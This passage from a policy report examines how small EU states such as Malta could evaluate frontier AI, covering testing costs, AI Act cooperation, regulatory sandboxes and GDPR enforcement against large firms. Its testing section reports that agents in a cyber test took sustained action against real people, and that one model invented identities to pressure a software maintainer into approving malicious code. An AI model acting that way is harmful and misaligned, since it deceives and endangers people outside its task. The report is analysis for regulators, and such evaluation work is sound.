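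However, METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers. Midway through, the company dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and capabilities.

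METR acknowledges that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. A regulator that depends on developers' voluntary cooperation has the same problem, and a small one has less to offer in return. The AI Office is better placed because it can demand information by law. Malta may benefit more from that power than from having its own test laboratory.

### People, computers and security

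Specialists have to *elicit* a model's abilities, which means getting its best performance out of it. They choose its tools, write its instructions and decide how long it may work. When a model fails, they must work out whether it lacks the ability or they set up the test badly. Someone also has to read through what it did when it succeeds. On Zero Energy, a pass mark alone would not have shown that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

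Regulators compete for these people with the companies they test, and benefit when they can hire from them. AISI recruited its chief technology officer from OpenAI, and its two research leaders have between them led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. But job offers from developers can create conflicts of interest. One member of METR's small team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. A small state with only one suitable specialist would have nobody to check her work if a developer offered her a job.

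Computing power is less of an obstacle than it may seem, because a closed model normally runs on the developer's own machines. The tester pays for usage and needs computers mainly for the test environment. AISI has priority access to more than £1.5 billion worth of public computing, which it can also use for research. Malta's €1.5 million machine is far smaller, but Malta would not have to run GPT-6.2 Astra on it to test the model.

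Anyone can download open-weight models, so a tester needs nobody's permission and can remove the safeguards itself, but it needs its own or rented hardware to run them. AISI found that two leading open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber attacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A small state could therefore test the abilities that criminals can get for free, though it would learn what the newest closed models can do only about half a year after their release.

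Security may be the hardest part for a small regulator. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents in one of its cyber tests had taken sustained action against real people. AISI had given the agents internet access because a real attacker would have it. Bot Mutiny describes an AISI test in which Claude Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into approving malicious code, though AISI said its investigations found no evidence of real-world harm.

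AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the institute then paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened controls on internet access, added live monitoring and reconsidered how it designs tests. Several of its teams worked on this with the NCSC's help, and it could not resume most testing until around the start of October. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority does not have several teams to spare, and it would also face a diplomatic problem if one of its test agents attacked a system in another country, such as a hospital in Sicily.

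### Every version needs a new test

A developer can change a model without changing its name. In AISI's tests, a newer version of Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on an easier network, "The Last Ones", in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the earlier version, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. A difference of that size could easily be luck, but the newer version also solved "Cooling Tower", an industrial control test that no earlier model had solved, in 3 of 10 attempts.

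Tests also stop being useful as models improve. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that no model had completed "The Last Ones", a small and weakly defended network, until April. By December, two models could beat a hardened network in every completed run. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

Once a model solves nearly every task in a test, testers cannot tell how capable it is. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR tried to estimate how long a task Claude Opus 4.6 could handle, measured by the time it would take a person, and got a range of 5 to 66 hours. The range was this wide because the model had solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and METR had too few harder ones to set an upper limit.

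A small state that paid for its own version of Zero Energy could therefore have an obsolete test within a year. The €3.50 per resident that a team of twenty would cost Malta each year covers only salaries. The team would also need money for new tests, outside firms and security.

### How much do larger governments spend?

By mid-2026, AISI had £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff, as well as policy and operations staff. It has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, according to the annual report of its parent department, DSIT. In October the government announced another £120 million for it, as reported in Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

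AISI's £66 million budget comes to a little under £1 per UK resident. The same budget would cost more than €130 per Maltese resident, though Malta would not need an institute that large. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so its budget works out to somewhat less than £660,000 for each of them. That is still several times any plausible civil service salary, because the money also pays for other staff and for research. If twenty Maltese specialists needed the same support, they would cost about €15 million a year, or more than €25 per resident.

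About 40 people work on AI safety at the EU's AI Office, fewer than half as many as AISI's technical staff, although the EU's population is more than six times the UK's. They presumably also have to read developers' reports and prepare legal cases, which AISI does not. The AI Office can compel access to a model, while AISI has to ask, but AISI probably has more people who can test a model once they have access. Small EU states such as Malta, Luxembourg and Estonia therefore share an office with strong legal powers but rather few testers.

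### Sharing under the AI Act

The AI Act gives national authorities three main ways to get technical help with their own cases.

| | Who can ask | Who pays | Deadline for help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts from the Scientific Panel | Any member state | The state may have to pay fees | None |
| Union AI testing support | National market surveillance authorities, the Commission and, for advice, the AI Board | The EU can finance it | None |
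| Joint investigations | National authorities or the Commission can propose one | The authorities taking part supply investigators | None |

Article 69 of the Act lets a member state call on the Scientific Panel's 60 experts to support its enforcement. The fees should be affordable. If an expert charged €1,000 a day, ten days' help would cost €10,000, less than a tenth of the yearly cost of a new post in Luxembourg. The experts' availability is a bigger worry, because they presumably have other jobs, and several countries may want the same two or three people when something goes wrong.

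Under Article 84, the Commission has to designate one or more bodies to test AI for national authorities, develop methods and give independent advice. For a small state this is potentially the most valuable of the three, because it would provide the laboratory as well as the people. A Maltese inspector who suspected a hiring agent of discriminating against Maltese speakers would still have to explain what to look for, but she could send the agent to a properly equipped team instead of trying to build a test between her other duties.

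If Malta and Germany jointly investigated the same agent, Malta could contribute complaints and test applications while the German authority supplied most of the engineers. Malta would gain a great deal, but only if Germany had a reason to start the investigation.

National authorities have had little occasion to use any of these arrangements. Most of the systems they would want to examine are high-risk, and the rules for those do not start until December 2027. Before then, the EU could help small states by running a few practice cases to find out how long a country such as Malta would wait for an expert after requesting one.

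The authorities already meet. In June 2026 they gathered at Italy's cybersecurity agency in Rome to compare how they were applying the Act and to work on common methods for evaluating AI systems, according to IDPC (2026), the office of Malta's data protection commissioner. The IDPC and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority each sent one person. Both volunteered as rapporteurs and together presented an overview of how ready the member states were.

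This is a clever use of two people, because whoever writes the overview has to ask every other country what it is doing and so learns whom to call. But participants in a meeting like this share methods and contacts, and nobody at this one tested a model on Malta's behalf.

### Malta and Cyprus

Malta's 2025 agreement with Cyprus's Digital Security Authority lets the two regulators exchange information without waiting for EU institutions or competing with Germany for attention. But it does not commit either regulator to do any testing for the other.

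Cyprus is not much larger than Malta, and neither country's authority has a team that can test frontier models. Their memorandum does not create one, but it could save work on ordinary AI systems. If banks in both countries bought the same lending tool, the Maltese authority could examine its data while the Cypriot authority tested its decisions, and they could share the results. The authorities would first have to agree on methods and on how to handle the company's trade secrets.

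A partnership between a small state and a large one would bring in more expertise, but the large state would need a reason to take part. Singapore's skill at testing in many languages has given large partners such a reason.

### Joint tests between countries

Singapore belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which governments launched in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members include the UK, the United States, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia, France and Kenya. The EU takes part as a single member, so Malta, Luxembourg and Estonia have no seats of their own. The network's first three joint tests were as follows.

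| Date | Led by | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | United States, UK and Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | General knowledge, made-up facts and ability in several languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages |
| July 2025 | Singapore for data leaks and fraud, UK for cybersecurity | A mix of open and closed models | How agents behave on tasks from public benchmarks |

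The institutes used the first test to try out the method, and learned that small differences in how they set up the same model could change its scores. Singapore and South Korea saw this again in 2026, when one agent did much better in Singapore's version of a test than in South Korea's.

The second exercise is the best example of what pooling can achieve. The institutes translated over 6,000 prompts and tested the models in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The tests covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property, and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards through prompting. According to the Singapore institute's paper on the exercise, the strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm, and AI judges were more reliable in some languages than in others. The participants also found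 that translators had to adapt prompts to the local culture, because a literal translation can make a realistic request sound strange.

No single institute could have done this well, since few of them employ speakers of both Telugu and Kiswahili. Each country easily contributed something that the others would have struggled to provide. The same arrangement would suit Malta, Estonia and Luxembourg, whose national languages were not among the ten tested. A developer has little commercial reason to check whether its safeguards work in Maltese.

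The third test focused mainly on how to evaluate agents and less on their scores. That was reasonable at the time, but it means a regulator could not learn from the exercise which agents to worry about.

The choice of models also limited what the tests could show about frontier models. Both models in the February test were open and more than six months old. Open models make joint work much easier, because every institute can run the same copy and no developer has to approve access for ten governments. To test the newest closed models, each government still mostly relies on the access it can negotiate.

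### The costs of pooling

Sharing test results takes time, and frontier models change quickly. AISI finished testing the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on 13 November and published on 1 December, about two weeks after OpenAI launched the model. That is fast for a government, but a small state relying on the published report learned what the model could do only after its citizens could buy access. AISI says it informs allied governments about emerging risks, so some may have heard earlier.

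Formal requests could take far longer. The AI Office has up to four months to say whether it will act on a national authority's request about a product it supervises. AISI went from its weakly defended network to Zero Energy in about eight months. An answer that arrives after four months may concern a version the developer has already replaced, although a finding about bad testing practices or missing documents would stay useful for longer.

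A small state also gets whichever tests its partners chose to run. So far AISI has run Zero Energy on three OpenAI models, and it expects to test other companies' models later. If Malta's main hospital uses software built on Claude, it can learn fairly little about that software from these results. Britain had good reason to start with attacks on company networks, but a country whose most pressing problem was biased hiring or bad medical advice in its own language might have tested for that first.

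Someone also has to interpret the results. Suppose the head of a Maltese power company reads that GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a secure network every time, and asks the Malta Digital Innovation Authority whether to disconnect anything. The official who answers needs to know that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards, that nobody was defending the network during the test, and that a setup error helped the models. She also needs to know that these caveats don't make the result reassuring, because attackers sometimes get around safeguards and many real networks are weaker than Zero Energy. The NCSC told British organisations to reassess their resilience immediately, and Malta would probably want to do the same.

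With pooling, a small state therefore needs only a small testing team of its own. Three good specialists would cost Malta about €350,000 a year at Luxembourg's rate, or around 60 cents per resident. They could read other institutes' reports critically, run small tests with free tools such as AISI's Inspect, and prepare Maltese versions of tests for larger institutes to run. They could also tell the AI Office what to examine when Malta asks for its help.

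Training existing staff would be cheaper than hiring, and Malta Digital Innovation Authority employees averaged 44.5 hours of training each in 2025. But that is little more than a working week, which is not enough to turn a certification officer into an evaluator. A few months at AISI, the AI Office or Singapore's institute might be enough, if Malta could spare the officer and persuade them to return.

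## Do regulatory sandboxes make small regulators better supervisors?

A regulatory sandbox is a programme in which a company develops or tests a product under a regulator's supervision and guidance, usually before it goes on sale. The company learns what the law requires while it can still change the design cheaply. The regulator can study a working AI system for months. Without a sandbox, officials in Malta or Luxembourg might see one only after somebody complains.

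Regulatory sandboxes seem to help the companies that enter them, but there is much less evidence about whether they benefit regulators. An authority with 16 specialists might nonetheless see a sandbox as free training for its staff.

### The duty to open one

The amended *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires every EU member state to have at least one AI sandbox running by 2 August 2027. The Digital Omnibus delayed the deadline by a year, as Lewis Silkin reported. A state can set up its sandbox jointly with others or join an existing one that gives its companies equivalent coverage, so Malta does not have to run one by itself.

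The European Commission adopted the detailed rules on 10 November 2026, three months after the original deadline. In April, the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) had noted that, without these rules, states had to design their sandboxes independently.

The new deadline is still rather late for training supervisors. Suppose a Maltese company applies on 2 August 2027. The authority can take three months to decide, and a short project might last nine more, so the exit report would arrive in August 2028. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems start in December 2027. An authority that waits for the deadline will therefore have to start enforcing those rules before it finishes its first project.

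EU governments have also agreed on common principles for sandboxes in every field, not only AI (*Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, The Brussels Times, 2026). These allow temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. In *National Regulatory Sandboxes*, Divissenko (2026) sees the Commission's proposal for them as a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The AI Act's sandboxes are stricter because they protect participants from fines but give them no general exemption from the rules.

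### From application to exit report

Suppose the Maltese firm with the hiring agent has not started selling it, and worries that it is biased against Maltese speakers. In a sandbox under the AI Act, the firm and the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) would go through these steps:

1. The firm applies. Under the European Union's *Article 58*, the authority must answer within three months, and small companies take part free of charge unless their project causes exceptional costs. Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026), a page on a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, reproduces the reasoning behind the new rules. It lets the authority consider its own capacity and how much it would learn from the project.
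2. The two sides agree a sandbox plan. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), an early draft of the rules, lists what goes in it, including the goals, the end date, the legal requirements at issue and the safeguards.
3. The firm tests the agent while officials advise it. They might first use invented applications, then let two employers try the agent on real applicants, with a person checking every rejection. Because the agent handles personal data, the data protection commissioner takes part too.
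4. If officials find a serious risk that nobody can reduce enough, they can suspend the test or end the firm's participation. They must tell the AI Office if they do.
5. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on what the firm did and what both sides learned. On request, it also gives the firm written proof of the activities it completed successfully.

After receiving the exit report, the firm still has to show that its agent complies with the Act, although market surveillance authorities must take the report "positively into account". That duty applies across the EU, so a report issued in Valletta should also help the firm in Berlin.

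The firm is also protected from fines under the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection extends to other laws only if the authority responsible for them helped supervise the project and gave guidance. The firm remains liable for damage to other people, so a real applicant whom the agent wrongly rejected during the trial could still sue.

This gives the regulator a strong reason to get its advice right. If an MDIA official wrongly tells the firm that its bias test is good enough, and the firm relies on that in good faith, the MDIA cannot fine the firm for the resulting breach, though it can still order the firm to fix the agent.

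### What the regulator is supposed to learn

The Act gives sandboxes five aims, including "evidence-based regulatory learning". Each authority must publish an annual report, or a summary of it, covering incidents, lessons and any rule changes it recommends. In principle, an official in Luxembourg could read how Malta tested a hiring agent and use the same method.

The exit reports would be more useful to her, but the authority can publish one only if the company agrees. Even the Commission and the AI Board need the company's agreement to read one. Companies have good reasons to protect trade secrets, but they also have a reason to keep quiet about failed tests, so the published reports will probably make AI products look better than they are. Other small regulators may then have to discover for themselves problems that the regulator that ran the project already knows about.

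### Four programmes

None of the programmes in the four countries began as an AI Act sandbox.

| Programme | Who can take part | Size or length | What participants get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malta's Technology Sandbox | Developers of emerging technologies, including AI | Ten active applications in 2025 | Tailored guidance under a "residency plan" with agreed milestones |
| Luxembourg's Sandkëscht | Any organisation established in Luxembourg | Usually 9 to 18 months | Data protection guidance and an exit report |
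| Estonia's AI testbed | Public bodies, companies and research organisations | A limited period for each real-world test | Legal advice, testing tools, computing power and, in some cases, a final report |
| Singapore's AI assurance pilot | Organisations that use generative AI, paired with testing firms | 17 organisations and 16 testing firms in 2025 | Tests by an outside specialist |

Malta's programme covers more than AI. In 2025 the Malta Digital Innovation Authority (MDIA) updated its guidelines to make it easier for decentralised autonomous organisations, which run on blockchain software, to take part. The MDIA counted two of the ten applications as still in progress from earlier years, five as considered for admission, two as admitted, two as under review, one as withdrawn and three as completed. These add up to 15, so some applications must appear in more than one category. The figures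 do not show how many projects involved AI. The MDIA's organisation chart has no sandbox unit, which suggests that the people who run the sandbox have other duties.

Malta has nevertheless gained some influence from running a sandbox early. Several member states asked the MDIA to explain how its sandbox worked, and the MDIA contributed to the AI Board subgroup that helped draft the new EU rules. It has also learned from a sandbox run by others, the European Blockchain Sandbox, where it worked on a project that combined digital identity with AI that estimates a person's age from their face. Joining a project like that lets a small authority study an unfamiliar technology while others do most of the organising.

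Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, opened Sandkëscht, an "isolated digital environment" (CNPD, 2024), in May 2024 to help local innovators test AI systems and comply with data protection law. Applicants have 12 weeks to respond to a call. The CNPD's participation charter requires them to show that they have an innovative project, a real commitment to data protection and a question within the CNPD's remit. OECD's *Sandkëscht* (2026) gives the usual length as 9 to 18 months. The lessons are likely to be more about when a firm may use personal data than about whether its AI gives safe or accurate answers.

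With Luxembourg's AI Factory, the CNPD also started a forum called "Regulation Meets Innovation", or Re.M.I. (CNPD, *The AI Act in Action*, 2026). CNPD (2025) describes the forum as a product of the sandbox. A forum can reach many companies with less staff time for each, but officials learn less about a product from discussing it than from testing it for months.

The separate AI Act sandbox planned in Luxembourg's AI bill has its own delay. The bill refers to a "trusted environment" for data that another bill was to create, but the government removed it from the other bill in February 2026. The Conseil d'État therefore would not yet say whether it would waive the second parliamentary vote.

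Estonia announced its testbed in February 2026, when it had no AI oversight law in force. Werner (2026) describes the process in *Estonia Launches AI Testbed to Support Safe, Trustworthy Development of High-Risk AI*, a post on an AI auditing company's blog. A project starts with a consultation about how risky the system is and which rules apply, and then gets its own testing plan. The service is free for government agencies and small and medium-sized companies. Real-world tests were due to begin in the second half of the year.

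Companies apply to Estonia's testbed through the Ministry of Justice and Digital Affairs, while the Consumer Protection and Technical Regulatory Authority (TTJA) is due to lead enforcement. The testbed offers cooperation with supervisory authorities, but unless someone makes sure that TTJA inspectors take part in the tests, only the ministry will gain the experience. It is also legally unclear whether the AI Act's protection from fines would cover companies in the testbed, because that protection applies to sandboxes set up by the authorities that enforce the Act.

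Specialist firms did the testing in Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation ran in early 2025. In a report that May, the foundation advised companies to test the risks that matter for their own product, to expect to need to create suitable test data, and to check the steps inside an application as well as its final answers. It also recommended using AI judges with care. In July 2025 the two bodies turned the pilot into a continuing sandbox. Singapore has no AI Act, so participants need no protection from AI-specific fines.

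Using outside testers saves scarce officials' time and gives Singapore a testing industry. But the testing firms keep most of the practical skill. Unless government engineers work alongside them, the government learns mainly what the firms choose to write down.

### Whose models do regulators see?

There is no public sign that a frontier developer has entered one of its models in any of the four programmes. Singapore's pilot deliberately tested applications rather than the models inside them. The European programmes mainly serve local innovators, who would usually license a frontier model or download an open one.

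EU law makes this unlikely to change. The Act's sandboxes are for AI systems, and since the Omnibus the AI Office has been responsible for most systems whose provider also made the model. The AI Office may open its own sandbox for these systems. A frontier developer that wanted supervised testing of its new agent would therefore go to the AI Office, and Malta's MDIA would see the agent only if the AI Office invited it to help.

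Luxembourg's existing sandbox, Sandkëscht, is a possible exception because it deals with data protection and accepts organisations of any size. Amazon has its European headquarters in Luxembourg and makes its own AI models, so it could presumably apply. But the sandbox would examine how Amazon used personal data, which is a small part of what a supervisor would want to know about a frontier model.

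A regulator can still learn something about a model from a company that builds on it. In the hiring example, MDIA officials could run the same applications through the agent before and after the developer updated the model, and see whether the scores changed. They could also ask the firm to try another developer's model. If several firms in the sandbox used the same model, officials might notice that all their products failed in the same way. Such evidence would give Malta the "well-founded" suspicion it needs to ask the AI Office to act.

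Officials would still learn little about the model's other abilities. A hiring agent that treats everyone fairly might run on a model that can break into a company network, and the sandbox project would not reveal it. Officials can learn more when a firm uses an open-weight model, because they can examine a copy of the model itself.

### Evidence from older sandboxes

The best evidence comes from finance. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first well-known regulatory sandbox in 2016. According to its *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), the FCA received 146 applications for the first two rounds and accepted 50, of which 41 were tested. About 90% of the firms that completed tests in the first round were continuing towards a wider launch.

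That is weak evidence of the sandbox's effect, because the FCA had chosen firms it thought were promising, and many of them might have launched anyway. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues provided stronger evidence in *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020), a study for the Bank for International Settlements, by comparing firms that entered with firms that did not. Entering raised the amount of capital a firm attracted by about 15%, and its probability of raising any by about 50%. The results suggest that the sandbox reassured investors about the firms and reduced regulatory costs.

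The effect on funding is probably real, although the comparison cannot completely rule out selection, since the FCA may have chosen firms for qualities that do not appear in the data. But the effect is not evidence of better supervision. Investors might value a regulator's approval whether or not the regulator had learned anything, and a careless regulator could attract just as much money to its firms for a while.

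Norway provides a better example of a regulator learning. Its data protection authority has run an AI sandbox since 2021 and publishes exit reports. In one project, the welfare agency NAV wanted to predict how people's sick leave would develop, so that caseworkers could avoid unnecessary meetings. The project found that NAV probably had legal authority to use such a tool, but that its authority to train the tool on people's past records was doubtful. This distinction is useful to any public body, and an inspector who had worked through it would recognise the problem next time. But one case does not show how much the authority's staff improved overall.

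Spain's AI supervisory agency published guidelines in December 2025 that drew on early sandbox work, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. Regulators in other countries can use them without running sandbox projects themselves. This helps small states such as Malta, but it also weakens the case for every state having its own sandbox.

Germany tested the process before opening a permanent sandbox. ZEVEDI (2026), a German research centre on responsible digitalisation, reports that companies mainly wanted guidance on the rules. It concluded that a sandbox has to actively organise the use of its findings. This seems right, because if an official spends a year answering one firm's questions and then changes jobs, the firm has received good advice but the regulator may keep none of what the official learned.

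None of this evidence measures supervisors' skill directly, though doing so would not be hard. An authority could give its officials the file of a flawed AI product before and after a sandbox project and count how many flaws they found. It could also record how often inspectors later reused a test from the sandbox. With so few staff, the numbers would be too small for firm conclusions, but they would be a better measure of skill than the number of participants.

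### Staff time and capture

The most practical objection is that a small regulator cannot spare the staff. If each project takes one specialist a day a week for 9 to 18 months, that time costs roughly €17,000 to €35,000 at the salary the CNPD budgeted for its new posts. Five projects at once would occupy one full-time specialist, or a sixteenth of the MDIA's technical and specialised staff, before counting lawyers and managers. The FCA has thousands of employees and could easily spare one specialist.

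How much a regulator loses by putting a specialist on a sandbox for a day a week depends on what the specialist would otherwise be doing. National authorities cannot enforce the high-risk rules until December 2027, so they have few serious AI cases to neglect, and a sandbox is one of the few ways to practise on the products they will soon have to judge. Once complaints start to arrive, the same day a week will take the specialist away from much more important work. Small states should therefore run their sandboxes intensively now and take fewer projects later, which is close to the opposite of what the EU's deadline encourages.

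Regulatory capture is harder to deal with. Malta's regulator already faces a conflict when it has to judge a firm it has helped. A sandbox makes this conflict worse, because an official who has advised a firm for a year may find it awkward to admit that her advice was wrong. The Act adds to the pressure by requiring authorities to use their discretion in sandbox projects "with the objective of supporting innovation".

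Competition between countries could also weaken supervision. The European Parliamentary Research Service warns that companies may choose less strict sandboxes. A small state has more to gain from attracting these companies, because a few dozen start-ups matter more to Malta's economy than to Germany's. Most of the people who would use their products live in other countries. The common selection rules limit this competition somewhat, and a foreign regulator can still investigate a product that has a favourable exit report.

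Defenders of sandboxes can fairly reply that keeping a distance from companies also has drawbacks, because an inspector who has only read documents is easy to fool. A new official at a small regulator cannot learn by watching colleagues handle dozens of cases, as one in a large agency can, and a course in AI auditing would not show them how a real firm's product fails. This argument is persuasive for ordinary AI products, provided the authority picks two or three projects for what they can teach and has its future inspectors do the testing. It is much weaker for frontier models, which the sandboxes barely cover.

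A joint sandbox could reduce both problems. Malta's 2025 agreement with Cyprus already covers sandboxes, and the new EU rules treat a memorandum of understanding as a suitable basis for a joint one. Maltese officials could advise a Maltese firm while Cypriot officials checked the tests and reviewed the exit report, and the two could swap roles for a Cypriot firm. Each authority would see twice as many products, and officials would not have to judge their own advice.

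## Have small regulators enforced digital rules against large foreign companies before?

Small regulators have enforced digital rules, mostly on personal data, against some of the world's largest technology companies. Luxembourg's data protection authority, the CNPD, fined Amazon €746 million in 2021, and Ireland's authority has imposed more than €4 billion in fines since 2018. Amazon, Meta and others changed how they use people's data. Collecting the fines has been much harder. A court annulled Luxembourg's fine, and Ireland collected just €125,000 in 2025.

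### The one-stop shop

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, allows fines of up to 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. Amazon handles the data of people in every EU country, so 27 authorities could in principle investigate the same practice and reach different conclusions. To avoid this, the GDPR's one-stop shop gives the lead to the authority in the country where a company has its main EU establishment. Amazon's is in Luxembourg, as the law firm Hunton noted when the CNPD fined Amazon. Meta, TikTok, LinkedIn and X have theirs in Ireland.

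These companies mostly chose Luxembourg and Dublin for tax and business reasons, so the rule gave two small countries power over them whether or not their regulators were ready. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) explains how the authorities share a case:

1. The lead authority investigates, either after a complaint or on its own initiative. People can complain in their own country, and their authority passes the complaint on.
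2. The lead authority sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned.
3. If one of them makes a well-reasoned objection, the lead authority must change its draft or refer the dispute to the European Data Protection Board, where every national authority has a seat.
4. The Board settles the dispute, and the lead authority issues the final decision.

The company can then appeal in the lead authority's national courts. This is nearly the reverse of the AI Act's rules on models. Luxembourg can decide a case under the GDPR, subject to objections from countries such as Germany, but under the AI Act it can only ask the European Commission, which makes the decision.

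### Luxembourg against Amazon

La Quadrature du Net, a French digital rights group, complained to the French authority about Amazon on 28 May 2018, three days after the GDPR took effect. The group's *Amazon Fined 746 Million Euros Following Our Collective Legal Action* (2021) says that 10,000 people joined the complaint, which concerned advertising targeted without users' free consent. The case then went to Luxembourg.

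An order by Luxembourg's lower administrative court, the Tribunal administratif (2021), describes the early stages of the case against Amazon. The CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority, opened its investigation in April 2019 and put one of its commissioners in charge. It sent Amazon its objections in June 2020 and held a hearing that November. The CNPD's president and two other commissioners then prepared a draft decision and sent it to the other EU authorities.

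Amazon had relied on "legitimate interest", a legal ground that can let a company use personal data without asking permission. In its 127-page final decision, dated 15 July 2021, the CNPD found that this ground did not cover Amazon's targeted advertising. It also found that Amazon had not informed customers properly or fully respected their rights to see, correct and delete their data. Besides the €746 million fine, the CNPD gave Amazon six months to comply and threatened a penalty of €746,000 for each day of delay, a daily sum that would pay for six of its planned AI posts for a year.

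Amazon filed a 135-page appeal in October 2021. It also asked the court to suspend the decision, arguing that switching to asking for consent would take tens of thousands of hours of engineering and be practically irreversible. Amazon objected to the regulator itself too, saying that one commissioner had served for 16 years when the law allowed 12, and that the commissioners took turns investigating cases and judging them. An authority with four commissioners can hardly avoid rotating these roles, which leaves it open to this objection from companies with good lawyers.

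The lower court rejected the appeal in March 2025, but the decision's effects remained suspended while Amazon could appeal again, according to the CNPD (2025). Amazon did so, and on 12 March 2026 the higher Administrative Court annulled the decision. Paperjam (2026), a Luxembourg business magazine, gives two reasons:

- In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an authority can impose a GDPR fine only if the company acted intentionally or negligently. The CNPD had not examined this in 2021.
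- The CNPD had moved almost automatically from finding breaches to imposing a fine, without properly considering whether another measure would be more suitable.

The CNPD (2026) blames the annulment on the later case law. That is a good excuse for the first mistake but a weaker one for the second, because the regulator could have compared the available measures in 2021.

The CNPD still achieved a lot. The court confirmed the main breaches, and by January 2026 Amazon had switched to asking for consent, which the CNPD considers lawful. The CNPD credits its own action for the change, but Amazon made it while the order was suspended, so other pressures may have helped, such as Ireland's 2024 decision rejecting the same legal ground for LinkedIn's targeted advertising.

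In August 2026 the CNPD was preparing a new decision with the 26 other EU authorities, according to RTL Lëtzebuerg's *No Annulatioun vu 746 Milliounen Euro Strof* (2026). It was assessing whether Amazon had been negligent and what penalty would be proportionate. More than eight years after the complaint, Amazon had no fine to pay, and the CNPD's president, Tine Larsen, said it was too early to know when the regulator would decide.

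The Commission also has to show intention or negligence before it fines a developer under the AI Act, so the AI Office's investigators should collect that evidence from the start.

Most of the CNPD's cases are far smaller than Amazon's. In 2025 it imposed seven fines totalling €216,061, all in national cases, according to its *Rapport annuel 2025*. The Amazon fine was about 3,450 times that total. The law firm CMS counts six fines rather than seven, ranging from €1,277 to €175,000, in its *GDPR Enforcement in Luxemburg* (2026).

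The CNPD therefore gets little practice at fighting a company like Amazon. Its employees had worked there for 4.7 years on average, so a typical one joined in 2021, when the Amazon investigation was nearly over. Unless the authority kept very good records, it may have lost much of what it learned in its biggest case when the people who worked on it left.

### Ireland's fines

Ireland has about 5.4 million people, and its Data Protection Commission (DPC) had 295 staff at the end of 2025, nearly four times as many as the CNPD. The DPC's funding that year was €29.12 million, about €1 million more than in 2024 and a little over €5 per resident. About a third of it was for costs other than pay.

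The DPC has imposed €4.04 billion in fines since May 2018. It fined LinkedIn €310 million and Meta €251 million in late 2024, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data Protection Commission issued fines of €652m in 2024*. In 2025 it fined TikTok €530 million for letting staff in China access Europeans' data without adequate protection. That was almost half of the €1.15 billion in fines that MLex's *Watchdogs issued €1.15bn in fines in 2025* reports for all European data protection authorities that year.

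An Irish court must confirm each fine before the DPC can collect it, and the money then goes to the government. In 2025 the DPC collected €125,000, about 0.02% of the fines it imposed that year. That money came from the City of Dublin Education and Training Board, which had accepted the findings and apologised. TikTok and LinkedIn appealed.

The low figure does not mean the companies will never pay, but they benefit from delay. At 3% interest, €530 million earns about €16 million a year, more than half of the DPC's annual funding.

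The DPC had also ordered TikTok to make its data transfers comply with the law within six months or suspend them. TikTok told the High Court that complying would mean relocating thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars. The court paused the orders until the appeal, on condition that TikTok told its users more about the transfers. The DPC challenged the pause, and in December 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the case.

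LinkedIn's appeal had not reached the main arguments by the end of 2025. The High Court was still deciding what kind of appeal Irish law allows, including whether a company can introduce evidence it never showed the regulator. Small states writing new AI enforcement laws could settle this question in advance and avoid a year or two in court.

### Slow decisions and outside pressure

Litigation is only one reason for the delays. In 2018 somebody asked Meta for data that it held about them, and Meta refused. The DPC took until October 2025 to issue a preliminary draft decision on the complaint, and Meta then went to court to challenge it.

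Some purely Irish cases, in which no foreign company's lawyers could have caused the delay, have been just as slow. In October 2019, the DPC began investigating a ransomware attack on a hospital laboratory in Tullamore. It finished its inquiry reports in March 2021 but did not produce a draft decision until December 2025.

Other European authorities have sometimes forced the DPC to go further. In December 2022 the European Data Protection Board told the DPC to carry out new investigations into how Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp used sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. The DPC sued, arguing that the Board had no power to order this, but the EU's General Court ruled against it in January 2025. In 2023 the Board also ordered the DPC to fine Meta for transferring data to the United States, although the DPC had not proposed a fine. The resulting fine of €1.2 billion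 was the largest under the GDPR at the time.

So a lead authority cannot simply protect a company by keeping its investigation narrow. The AI Act gives member states no comparable power over the Commission.

### Ireland's AI cases

The DPC has probably changed more AI products through conversations than through fines. Companies that plan to train a model on Europeans' data, or launch a new chatbot, often show it their plans first. The DPC reviews the documents, raises concerns and recommends changes. Its annual report gives these examples:

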